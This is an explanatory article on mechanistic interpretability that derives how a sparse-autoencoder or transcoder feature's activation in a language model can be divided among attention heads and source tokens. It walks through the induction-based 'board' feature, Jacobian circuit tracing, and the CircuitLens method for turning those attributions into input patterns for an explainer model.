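# Attributing a language-model feature to attention heads: finding the input patterns that drive it

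## Why is the word that activates a feature often not the word that caused it?

In mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, a feature is one learned direction in a model's internal activity. At every word of a text, the feature has an activation, a number that is zero on most text and rises on text of a particular kind. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by looking at the words where its activation is highest, but for many features the cause is an earlier word. An attention head, a part of the model that copies information between words, brought information forward from that earlier word, which raised the activation. Attributing a feature to attention heads means working out how much of its activation came through each head and from each earlier word.

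### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. "Blackboard", for example, may be split into "black" and "board". Nearly all such models are transformers, and much interpretability work uses the description of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Attribution depends on being able to split this sum into its terms and ask what each one contributed.

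The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Only the attention layers move information between tokens, and each has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model on which researchers still test many methods, has 144 heads in total.

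Leaving out some constants, the output of one head at position $t$ is

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the weight with which the head reads from that position. The weights for a given $t$ sum to one and make up the attention pattern. A head can put weight on the current token as well as on earlier ones.

The formula has two separable parts. The QK circuit ("query" and "key") compares the residual stream at $t$ with the stream at each position up to $t$ to determine where the head attends. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is the matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head copies from each position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe a trick that most later attribution methods rely on, which is to run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns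 held fixed. A head's output is then a weighted sum with one term for each token it reads from.

### From neurons to features

Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. This makes it hard to analyze the layer neuron by neuron, which seems the natural approach and is the one the first attempts took. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

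A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. It approximates a vector of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also read the strongest activating texts for 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which. They could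 interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, which is not a meaningful difference at that sample size.

In both kinds of network the activation of feature $i$ comes from one short calculation:

$$a_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the network's input at one token position, $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The more $x$ points along the encoder vector, the higher the activation. Each feature also has a decoder vector, which the network scales by the activation and adds to the output. Training penalises both the error in the output and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Some newer SAEs use a stricter cut-off called JumpReLU, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as giving zero below a threshold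 learned for each feature and leaving larger values unchanged.

The case against neurons has weakened lately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how distinguishable a unit's activating texts are. Neurons in the model Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range of activation. They also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of individual neurons, and that in the late layers of several models these copies account for more than half of all feature activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends learning as much as possible from neurons before turning to learned features, but acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Using neurons doesn't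 solve the problem of the missing cause, because a neuron reads the same residual stream as a transcoder feature.

The formula for $a_i(x)$ includes only one position, that of the activating token, where the feature fires. But after several layers, most of $x$ at that position is not about the token's own identity, because attention heads have been adding information from earlier positions. The encoder vector responds to this information the same way it responds to the token itself, so the activation alone can't be used to tell which one caused the feature to fire.

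### How researchers usually describe a feature

Researchers have thousands or millions of features to interpret, so they use another language model, the explainer model, to interpret them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active, along with the activations, and asked for a short description. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's activations, then correlated the predictions with the real values. OpenAI's announcement of the work released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

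Later pipelines followed the same plan with different details. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and picked 40 activating 32-token examples for each feature. They emphasised the activating tokens in the text, listed their activation strengths after it, and asked the explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the examples had in common. When they used only the strongest examples, the descriptions were specific but failed to cover the feature's weaker activations. When they used examples from every tenth of the activation range, the descriptions could become too vague to be useful.

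Neither choice identifies the cause. OpenAI acknowledged that the original method did not try to explain the mechanism behind a neuron's behaviour, so even a high-scoring description was only a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly, checking whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts its description covered and whether intervening on the neuron had the effect the description implied. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

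Two specific problems make context-dependent features harder to explain. Emphasizing the token where the feature fired steers the explainer model towards that token and away from earlier ones. A 32-token window may also cut off the source token, the earlier token from which a head brought the information. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features active over longer contexts, and left those for future work.

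### The "board" feature

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a feature that shows how badly the activating token can mislead. The paper's SAEs were trained on the outputs of all the heads in an attention layer, joined end to end into a single vector. The feature comes from the SAE for the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model made for interpretability research. On the text "blackboard: shared black", it fires on the second "black".

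The feature fires on the second "black" because of induction, which language models learn because text repeats itself. If "board" followed "black" once, it may well do so again. Elhage and colleagues had already found attention heads that perform induction in small models. An induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, and copies that token. In the example, it attends from the second "black" to the earlier "board". Kissane and colleagues therefore read the feature as "'board' is next by induction". It should fire on the second appearance of any token that "board" followed the first time, so the activating token could be "black", "chalk", "key" or "card", but the source token is always "board".

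The feature fires when "board" is about to be repeated from earlier in the text. An explainer model might miss the repetition and generate a simpler description, that the feature fires whenever "board" is about to come, because the emphasised tokens have little in common but in many of the examples the next word is "board". Kissane and colleagues tested the simpler description and found it false. The feature did not fire on sentences where the model confidently predicts "board" with no repetition to go on, such as one about a student running fingernails along a chalk-, but it did fire when they put a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence. They also found that the feature does not respond to induction in general. On random sequences of tokens that then repeated, it was active only where "board" was the next token to be repeated.

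For the main test, on ordinary text, the researchers wrote a proxy, a simple rule that flags a token if it appeared earlier with "board" right after it. They then compared the flagged tokens with the feature's activations. The proxy flagged nearly every token on which the feature was strongly active. At weak activations, the feature produced many false positives, firing on tokens where the proxy found no "board" induction.

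By reading examples, Kissane and colleagues confirmed that some of the mid-strength cases were loose versions of the pattern that the rule was too strict to catch. They also offer two plausible explanations that they did not test here. The SAE had only about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so a concept without its own feature may show up as a faint mixture of several others, and superposition would cause some interference anyway. The interpretation of the feature is therefore least secure for weak activations, although most of the feature's total activation comes from genuine "board" induction.

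They then looked for the opposite error, where the rule matched but the feature did not activate. They found 68 cases in a dataset of a million tokens and checked each one by hand. All of them technically fit the pattern, but "board" was clearly not the word to predict. Often a stronger repetition pointed to another token. One example is a block of code that registers functions with names such as "onBoardUpdate" and "onChallengeAdd". Because "Board" has followed "on" once, the rule also matches at "on" further down. But each later line writes its function name twice, so at the second "on" of the "Challenge" line, the obvious continuation is "Challenge".

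These misses are evidence for the reading and against the crude rule. However, the researchers judged that "board" should not come next after seeing that the feature had not fired, so this evidence should be treated with some caution. Calculating a miss rate from the number 68 would also require knowing how many true cases the million tokens contained.

Evidence from inside the model supports the same reading. Kissane and colleagues divided the feature's activations over 10 million tokens among the heads of its layer, and one induction head explained 94% of the variance. When they divided the activations among source tokens, "board" explained most of the variance, and over 99.9% of it for activations above 5. They also ablated (removed) the feature and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Of the total damage, 82% occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

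Many other features in the same SAE work like "board". Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that depend mainly on the same induction head, about 5% of all the features that ever fire. Of these, 450 passed an automatic check for induction behaviour, compared with only 3 of 500 comparison features. An SAE trained on attention outputs is bound to contain many such features, but transcoder features, which are computed from the whole residual stream, are seldom tied to a single word either. Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 transcoder features in their blind comparison, and judged that only 6 of them fire on one particular token regardless of context.

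Simpler cases appear in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature there that fires on "then" in sentences like "If that's his attitude, then", using information from "If". A person reading the examples could probably guess that "If" is the source. A harder case is a feature that fires at the end of web addresses, but less strongly when the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws the head's attention away. Collecting texts that strongly activate a feature won't reveal the words that suppress it.

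*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between where a feature fires and what made it fire. Its method, CircuitLens, tries to close the gap by also showing the explainer model the source tokens. Head attribution addresses the question that must be answered first for each activating text, namely which earlier tokens raised the feature there and through which heads.

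## How is a feature's activation divided among heads and earlier tokens?

CircuitLens divides a feature's activation using a formula that Dunefsky and colleagues derived for transcoders. For one token at which the feature fires in a given text, the formula assigns a positive or negative number to every pair of an attention head and a source token. This works because almost every operation between a head's output and the feature is addition.

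### Deriving the formula

Suppose feature $i$ of a transcoder fires at position $t$. Its value before ReLU, the pre-activation, is

$$p_i=e_i\cdot x_t+b_i$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder vector, $x_t$ is the residual stream that enters the transcoder and $b_i$ is the bias, a constant. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so as long as the feature is active, $p_i$ is also its activation.

The residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding (the vector it started with), the outputs of the earlier MLP layers and the outputs of the attention heads. The dot product of $e_i$ with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so

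$$p_i=b_i+e_i\cdot\text{embedding}_t+\sum_m e_i\cdot\text{mlp}^m_t+\sum_h e_i\cdot\text{output}^h_t$$

Every component of the model that wrote to position $t$ now has its own term. For a head, the term can be split once more, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads from. Substituting that sum gives the head attribution, the share of head $h$ from source token $s$:

$$\text{share}(h,s)=A^h_{t,s}\,\big(e_i\cdot W^h_{OV}\,x^h_s\big)$$

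Here $x^h_s$ is the residual stream at the source token just before the head's layer. The attention weight $A^h_{t,s}$ multiplies the bracket, which measures how the copied information affects this feature and can be large or small, positive or negative. A token can therefore receive most of a head's attention and still have a share of zero if what the head copies from it is at right angles to the encoder vector.

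The bracket also equals $(W_{OV}^{h\top}e_i)\cdot x^h_s$, the form Dunefsky and colleagues give. The vector $W_{OV}^{h\top}e_i$ depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoder, so a researcher can compute it once and then take its dot product with the residual stream at every position of every text. It is in effect a new feature vector, whose dot product with the residual stream is large at positions that would activate feature $i$ if head $h$ attended to them.

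Dunefsky and colleagues state the formula for heads in layers before the transcoder's, while Golimblevskaia and colleagues also include heads in the same layer. Including them is correct for models such as GPT-2, where each layer runs its heads before its MLP, so $x_t$ already includes their output. In the Pythia models, which run the heads and MLP in parallel, a layer's heads can't affect that layer's transcoder.

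### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A text has two tokens, and a feature fires on the second. Two heads, A and B, write to that position.

| Contribution | Attention weight | Effect of what the head copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, first token | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Head A, second token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head B, first token | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Head B, second token | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
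| Other layers | | | 0.9 |
| Bias | | | −1.5 |
| **Activation** | | | **3.0** |

Adding up the four head shares by head gives 4.1 for A and −0.5 for B. Adding them by source token gives 3.0 for the first token and 0.6 for the second. The first token's total equals the activation only because the remaining entries happen to cancel. Both sums lose information. Head B looks almost irrelevant at −0.5, but it lowers the feature by 1.0 with what it copies from the first token and raises it by 0.5 with what it copies from the second. B attends equally to both tokens, so its attention pattern doesn't reveal these opposite effects.

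Head A's share from the first token is 4.0, or 133% of the activation. A share can exceed 100% when other shares are negative, and this happens in real models. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a feature of GPT-2 Small that fires inside square brackets, on texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The main contribution came from a feature for the opening bracket in the first MLP layer, mostly through a single attention head. This contribution was 104.1% of the activation at the "1", 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". By the "3" the inner bracket has closed, and a feature for "]" lowers the activation through the same head. All the other contributions at that token sum to −214.2%. A statement such as "this head explains 80% of the activation" therefore means little unless the negative shares are also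 given.

### Frozen attention and normalisation

The derivation treats each head's attention weights as constants, fixed at their recorded values, which is called the frozen-attention assumption. For a single text, the shares add up with or without this assumption, because the equations only rewrite a sum the model has already computed. The assumption determines how to interpret a share.

A source token can affect the feature by supplying information that a head copies and by helping to determine how much attention the head gives it. The share covers only the copying. Suppose head A in the example had divided its attention equally. Its two shares would be 2.5 and 0.25 instead of 4.0 and 0.1, and the activation would be 1.65 instead of 3.0. The unequal attention therefore accounts for 1.35 of the activation, almost half, but no row of the table shows this. Dunefsky and colleagues accept this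 limitation and argue that knowing what information a head takes from each token is already very useful. Explaining the attention weights requires a separate calculation, QK attribution.

Normalisation needs similar treatment. The models that Dunefsky and colleagues used apply LayerNorm before each attention or MLP layer. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, which depends on every term in the stream. A larger contribution from one head would therefore slightly shrink all the others, and no term's contribution could be calculated separately. The usual solution is to fix the divisor at its recorded value. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the divisor by comparing the length of the residual stream vector before and after LayerNorm, then multiply the feature vector by the resulting constant. Strictly speaking, the share formula should contain two such constants,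 one for the head's input at $s$ and one for the transcoder's input at $t$.

The MLP layers, a third source of nonlinearity, cause no difficulty at this stage because the outputs of earlier MLP layers are already vectors in the residual stream, and the formula only adds them up. The MLP layers become a problem when a researcher wants to trace where those outputs came from.

### The objection about ReLU

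When Kissane and colleagues first described their version of the method, a reader pointed out that a feature's activation is the output of ReLU, which is nonlinear, so it wasn't clear that each head made a definite contribution. They replied that they always split the value before ReLU. That value is a linear function of the heads' outputs, and it equals the activation whenever the feature is active.

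The reply is correct, and it also covers JumpReLU, which leaves values above its threshold unchanged. But it also means the shares can't be used to predict what would happen if a head's contribution were missing. In the example, removing head A's 4.0 leaves a pre-activation of −1.0, which ReLU turns into zero, so the activation drops by 3.0 rather than 4.0. In the real model, the removal would also change what later layers compute, so finding the actual effect requires an ablation experiment.

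The shares are also of little use for texts where the feature is inactive, because there is no activation to divide. The pre-activation is still a sum, and splitting it may help show what suppressed the feature. But methods that start from activating texts, including CircuitLens, exclude these texts.

### Features of an attention layer

Kissane and colleagues train their SAEs directly on the heads' outputs, which makes the division simpler. Each head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, which are the parts of the source tokens' residual streams that the head copies. An output matrix then maps this sum back into the residual stream, where it mixes with the sums from the other heads. The SAE takes its input before this mapping, when each head's sum still has its own section of a long vector. Kissane and colleagues chose this point because it shows which head each part of a feature belongs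 to.

Write $z_h$ for the stretch belonging to head $h$, and cut the feature's encoder vector into matching slices $w_{i,h}$. Leaving out the bias, the pre-activation is

$$p_i=\sum_h w_{i,h}\cdot z_h$$

Each term is the direct feature attribution of one head. Unlike the worked example, there is no entry for "other layers", because the SAE's input contains only the head outputs of one layer. Splitting each $z_h$ into contributions from its source tokens, with the attention pattern frozen, gives direct feature attribution by source position. In the previous section, the 94% figure for the "board" feature comes from attribution by head, and the 99.9% figure comes from attribution by source token.

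Dividing a feature's activation by source position can show a simple cause that dividing it by head might miss. Another feature that Kissane and colleagues examined fires within questions that begin with "Which". Its activation is spread over several heads, with no obvious main one, but most of the variance comes from the "Which" source tokens. The top three contributing heads all copy mainly from those tokens.

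Kissane and colleagues also devised a score that requires no text at all. It uses the feature's decoder vector, which can also be cut into one slice $d_{i,h}$ per head. The weight-based score of head $h$ is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,h}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

that is, the length of the head's slice divided by the summed lengths of all the slices. In a layer with two heads whose slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, the scores are 57% and 43%. The score is cheap enough to compute for every feature of every SAE, and it is how Kissane and colleagues found their 586 candidate induction features: they took those with a score of at least 60% for one induction head.

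They call the score a proxy, and it is a fairly loose one. Lengths are never negative, so the score can't show whether a head raises or lowers the feature. It also doesn't measure the contributions of source tokens. The score is computed from the decoder, but the activation comes from the encoder, and the two may weight the heads differently. The score is best suited to choosing which features to examine more closely.

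A transcoder feature has no such slices, because the heads' outputs have already merged before they reach it. The nearest equivalent is the vector $W_{OV}^{h\top}e_i$ from the derivation. Multiplying it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary ranks the tokens by how much they would raise the feature if head $h$ attended to them. Dunefsky and colleagues call this de-embedding. They also use it without a head, multiplying the embeddings directly with the encoder vector. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

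Lists of this kind are less reliable in newer models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues computed one without a head for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on forms of the word "all". The top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated the feature when run through the model. This late in a model, much of the residual stream no longer resembles the original embeddings, which is probably why multiplying with those embeddings is so uninformative. Head attribution avoids this problem by using the actual residual stream.

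### Tracing a share further back

The residual stream at a source token's position may hold much more than the token itself. In an example from Kissane and colleagues, the text is "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", and a feature that fires on "She" owes part of its activation to the source token "anda". SAEs trained on the residual stream show that two features at "anda" contribute to this share. One fires on names ending in "anda" and the other on "Amanda" specifically, so the head was passing on information about the whole name.

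This step is possible because $x^h_s$, like $x_t$, is a sum, so each of its terms has its own part of the share. Ge and colleagues applied the same idea to a GPT-2 Small feature that predicts single capital letters by induction. On a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice, the feature fires on the second "Web", and most of its activation comes from the first "M". A single feature for "M" at that position accounted for 35.0% of the activation, and the next seven features together accounted for another 33.0%. Most of the activation arrived through one induction head.

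*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) uses the same quantities to study attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given pair of tokens, the tool passes the source token's residual stream through the head's OV circuit and scales the result by the attention weight. It then splits this result into pairs of features, one at the source and one in the head's output. In one induction head that matches rhyming words, the leading pair was "current token is a newline" at the source and "say a newline" in the output. Rhyme affected where the head attended, but the head copied the same information as in ordinary induction.

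Kissane and colleagues combine these steps in a procedure called recursive direct feature attribution. It starts with a feature of an attention layer and divides the feature's activation by source position. It then takes the share from one source position, divides it among the residual-stream features there, and divides each of those features' shares among the earlier layers that wrote it. If one of those layers is an attention layer, its output can be divided into features of that layer's SAE, and the procedure starts again from one of those features.

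It has to stop when it reaches an MLP layer. The neurons' activation function is nonlinear, so the output of the layer is not a sum of separate effects of its inputs. One way around this is to take the derivative of the MLP layer, but the result holds only near one particular input. Transcoders are a better solution, since they replace the MLP layer with features whose inputs and outputs are both simple dot products. If an earlier transcoder feature $j$ has activation $a_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$, its contribution to a later feature at the same token is

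$$a_j\,(d_j\cdot e_i)$$

The bracket is the same for every text, and only $a_j$ changes.

With this, Dunefsky and colleagues can go backwards through heads and MLP layers alike. At each stage they have a vector $v$, which starts as the encoder vector $e_i$, and look for the components whose outputs have the largest dot product with it. They then replace $v$ to continue from one of those components:

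- If the component is a head reading from token $s$, the new vector is $A^h_{t,s}W_{OV}^{h\top}v$.
- If it is transcoder feature $j$, the new vector is $(v\cdot d_j)\,e_j$.

The number of possible routes grows very quickly, so the algorithm keeps only a fixed number of the strongest at each step. It then merges the remaining routes into one graph. The graph can also include error nodes for the dropped contributions and the transcoders' errors.

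### Why shares from different depths must not be added

Head A's share of 4.0 from the first token can be broken down further. Suppose the residual stream at that token consists of the embedding, which supplies 2.5 of the share, an MLP feature that supplies 1.0 and an earlier head that supplies 0.5. Adding these three numbers to the 4.0 gives 8.0, which counts the same contribution twice. This mistake is easy to make in a list of "top contributors" drawn from several steps, where a head and the feature whose information it carried may appear next to each other as if they were separate causes.

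A valid sum counts each route exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their graphs, the final feature's activation equals the sum of the attributions of all the starting points, which are the embeddings and the error terms. The sum can also be taken partway along the routes, as long as each route is counted at only one point. To avoid double counting when it merges routes, Dunefsky and colleagues' algorithm records the stretches they share and counts each stretch once.

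A further problem with recursive direct feature attribution is that the numbers change scale from one step to the next. Kissane and colleagues traced a layer 10 feature on the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". At the last token, the largest share by source position was 0.52, from "is". One of the residual-stream features at "is" contributed 0.06. The next step divided that feature's activation among earlier layers, and the largest entries were 3.14 for an MLP layer and 2.61 and 2.21 for two attention layers. These entries are parts of the residual-stream feature's own activation, not of the 0.06 it contributed to the layer 10 feature.

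To compare the parts of the residual-stream feature with the earlier numbers, a researcher would first have to scale them down so that they add up to 0.06, including the bias. Dunefsky and colleagues' method does this scaling automatically, since each new $v$ contains the factors from the steps before it. Its shares stay in units of the original activation at every depth, so they can be compared across depths, though not added.

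### Indirect paths and the Jacobian

The "Dave" example shows another limitation of dividing a feature's activation according to the last head. Kissane and colleagues' trace indicates that information about "Dave" moved first to "is" and then to the final token. The direct attribution for "Dave" is just 0.11 because it includes only what a layer 10 head copied directly from that position, while everything that passed through "is" is attributed to "is".

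Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, handle such detours with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector would change another. Theirs runs from the residual stream at an earlier layer and position to the residual stream where the later feature reads it. They compute it with the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the outputs of the MLP layers all fixed. Two ways to get from one layer to the next remain. Information can stay where it is in the residual stream, or a head can copy it from one position to another. The Jacobian is the sum over every possible sequence of such steps:

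$$J=\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{steps}}\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the identity matrix if the information stays in place and $A\,W_{OV}$ if a head moves it. The contribution of an earlier feature $j$ to feature $i$, in the simple case where $j$ writes to one layer only, is then $a_j$ times the product of its decoder vector, the Jacobian and the encoder vector $e_i$.

If only one attention layer lies between the two features, this is the head attribution formula summed over heads, with the source token's residual stream narrowed to one feature. With two attention layers, the sum also includes two-step routes, in which one head copies information from $s$ to an intermediate token and a second head copies it from there to $t$. Head attribution assigns such a route to the second head and the intermediate token, while the Jacobian assigns it to the feature at $s$, where the information came from.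 If an MLP layer transforms the information on the way, the route instead appears as two links with a transcoder feature between them.

Because everything nonlinear is fixed, the contributions to a later feature again add up to its pre-activation. They come from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders do not reproduce. A single backward pass from the later feature, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the contributions of all the earlier features.

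The backward pass returns only the sum over all routes, so it doesn't show how much each head contributed. Listing the routes separately soon becomes impractical. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. With 12 heads per layer and three layers to cross, there are more than 2,000 combinations of heads, before counting the different tokens a route can pass through. Kamath and colleagues recover figures for individual heads ("head loadings") by placing features at every layer, so that no link between features passes through more than one head.

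The methods differ in what they need and in what they can tell a researcher:

| Method | Needs | Divides the activation among |
|---|---|---|
| Head attribution | A transcoder and one run of the model on the text | Pairs of head and source token, with a remainder from other layers |
| Direct attribution by head | An SAE on the attention layer and one run | The heads of that layer |
| Direct attribution by source position | The same, with the attention patterns | Source tokens, for one head or all of them |
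| Recursive direct attribution | SAEs on the residual stream and the attention layers, one run | Earlier features step by step, as far back as the nearest MLP layer |
| Attribution with the Jacobian | Transcoders for the MLP layers, one run and a backward pass | Earlier features, embeddings and errors, with all head routes combined |
| Weight-based score | Only the SAE's decoder | The heads of one layer, without sign, source token or text |

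CircuitLens uses head attribution to find the important heads and source tokens, and the Jacobian to find the important earlier features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say the Jacobian makes feature attributions more reliable. The two sets of numbers overlap because an earlier feature at a source token usually reaches the later one through heads that head attribution has already counted. This overlap does not matter for finding the words in a text that drive a feature, because that requires only head attribution.

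## How do attributions become a readable input pattern?

Head attribution produces far more numbers than a person or an explainer model can use. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a last-layer feature that fires on the thirtieth token of a text has 144 × 30 = 4,320 shares for that text alone. CircuitLens reduces them to a few words. It records where a feature fires, samples 100 of those activations, computes the shares for each one and keeps the unusually large shares. It then hides all the text except the activating token and the source tokens that those shares came from. The remaining text is the input pattern, which goes to the explainer model.

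### Choosing the texts

Golimblevskaia and colleagues stored the features' activations on about 24 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They first split the text into sentences and dropped the shortest and longest 5%, duplicates, and sentences made up only of numbers or symbols.

Because the model reads each sentence separately, the cause of an activation must be in that sentence, whereas the 32-token window in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline can cut off the source token. But a feature that depends on earlier sentences will either not fire or fire for some other reason. The "board" feature, for instance, could show its induction behaviour only on sentences that contain the whole repetition.

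Most pipelines then sample the texts on which a feature is most active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, took the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) still calls this the dominant approach. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think that using only the top examples is sensible for neurons, whose activations are often noisy. But because SAEs and transcoders are trained to give each feature a single meaning, the researchers want evidence from the whole range of activation strengths for these features.

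A plain random sample would consist almost entirely of weak activations, because most activations are close to zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore sort the activations into 20 bins by strength and give every activation in a bin of size $n$ the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{n^{0.9}}$$

They then draw 100 activations without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. A bin of $n$ activations has a total weight of $n\times n^{-0.9}=n^{0.1}$, which grows very slowly with $n$. If the weakest bin holds 100,000 activations and the strongest holds 10, their total weights are about 3.2 and 1.3. The weakest bin is then only about 2.5 times as likely to supply the first example, although it is 10,000 times as large.

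Golimblevskaia and colleagues call these quantile bins, a term that normally means bins with equal numbers of items. But then all the weights would be the same and the formula would have no effect. It works as intended only if the bins differ in size, as they would if each covered an equal range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gets a similar mixture more simply, by combining up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

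Sampling the whole range also brings in more activations that may mean nothing, possibly including some of the "board" feature's weak ones. Head attribution can't filter them out, because it divides up any activation in the same way, whether it is spurious or real.

### Keeping the largest shares

For each sampled activation, CircuitLens computes the share of every pair of a head and a source token. It then converts the shares to z-scores:

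$$z=\frac{\text{share}-\text{mean share}}{\text{standard deviation of the shares}}$$

Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep the pairs whose z-scores mark them as outliers, but they don't state the cut-off. An earlier study of neurons that promote a particular next token, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), used a cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean. It scored whole heads by taking the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, and did not divide the result among source tokens.

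A z-score cutoff is convenient because activations differ greatly in size between features, so a fixed threshold would suit only some of them. However, the cutoff can discard most of an activation. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, one with a share of 2.0 and the rest with 0.003 each. The large share has a z-score of about 32 and the others are all just below zero, so the cutoff keeps only one pair. The 999 discarded shares add up to about 3.0, or 60% of what the heads contributed.

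Real models do contain diffuse features like this. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. The combined output of several such heads is approximately a linear summary of the surrounding text, and Gibson used this to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to context. Many words each contribute a little to such a neuron's activation, so an input pattern made from one or two outlier words would misrepresent it.

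Small contributions can also matter more together than they do separately. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word split into several tokens. It patches the outputs of individual heads, replacing them with values from another run, and measures how much of the gap between the runs this closes. Patching one head closed 17% of the gap and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. Patching the whole attention layer closed 53%, with the rest of that effect spread thinly over the other heads. The shares of a single feature always add up exactly, so they can't reveal an interaction like this, which depends on what later layers do with the heads' outputs.

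Applying the cut to pairs of heads and source tokens can also discard the main cause of an activation. If a source token contributes a moderate amount through each of eight heads, its total contribution can be the largest even though no single share is large enough to survive the cut. The feature that fires inside questions beginning with "Which" is a likely example, since its activation comes mostly from one word but is spread over several heads. Adding up the shares for each source token before applying the cut would keep that word.

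The z-score cutoff can also keep too much. Multiplying every share by the same number leaves the z-scores unchanged, so they don't measure how much the heads contributed overall. If a feature responds to the activating token itself and the heads add almost nothing, the largest of their tiny shares may still qualify as outliers, and the pattern would then include a source token that hardly mattered. Reporting the percentage of the activation that the kept pairs account for would show when the cutoff keeps too much or too little.

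Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe the kept pairs as strong contributions to the feature's activation, so the pattern probably leaves out words that lower it. It would then omit words like "twitter", which weakens a GPT-2 feature for the ends of web addresses.

### Masking the rest of the text

CircuitLens keeps the activating token and the selected source tokens and masks everything else. An underscore replaces a gap of one to three tokens, and "[...]" replaces a longer one. The explainer model receives only these fragments, with the most strongly activating token marked in each.

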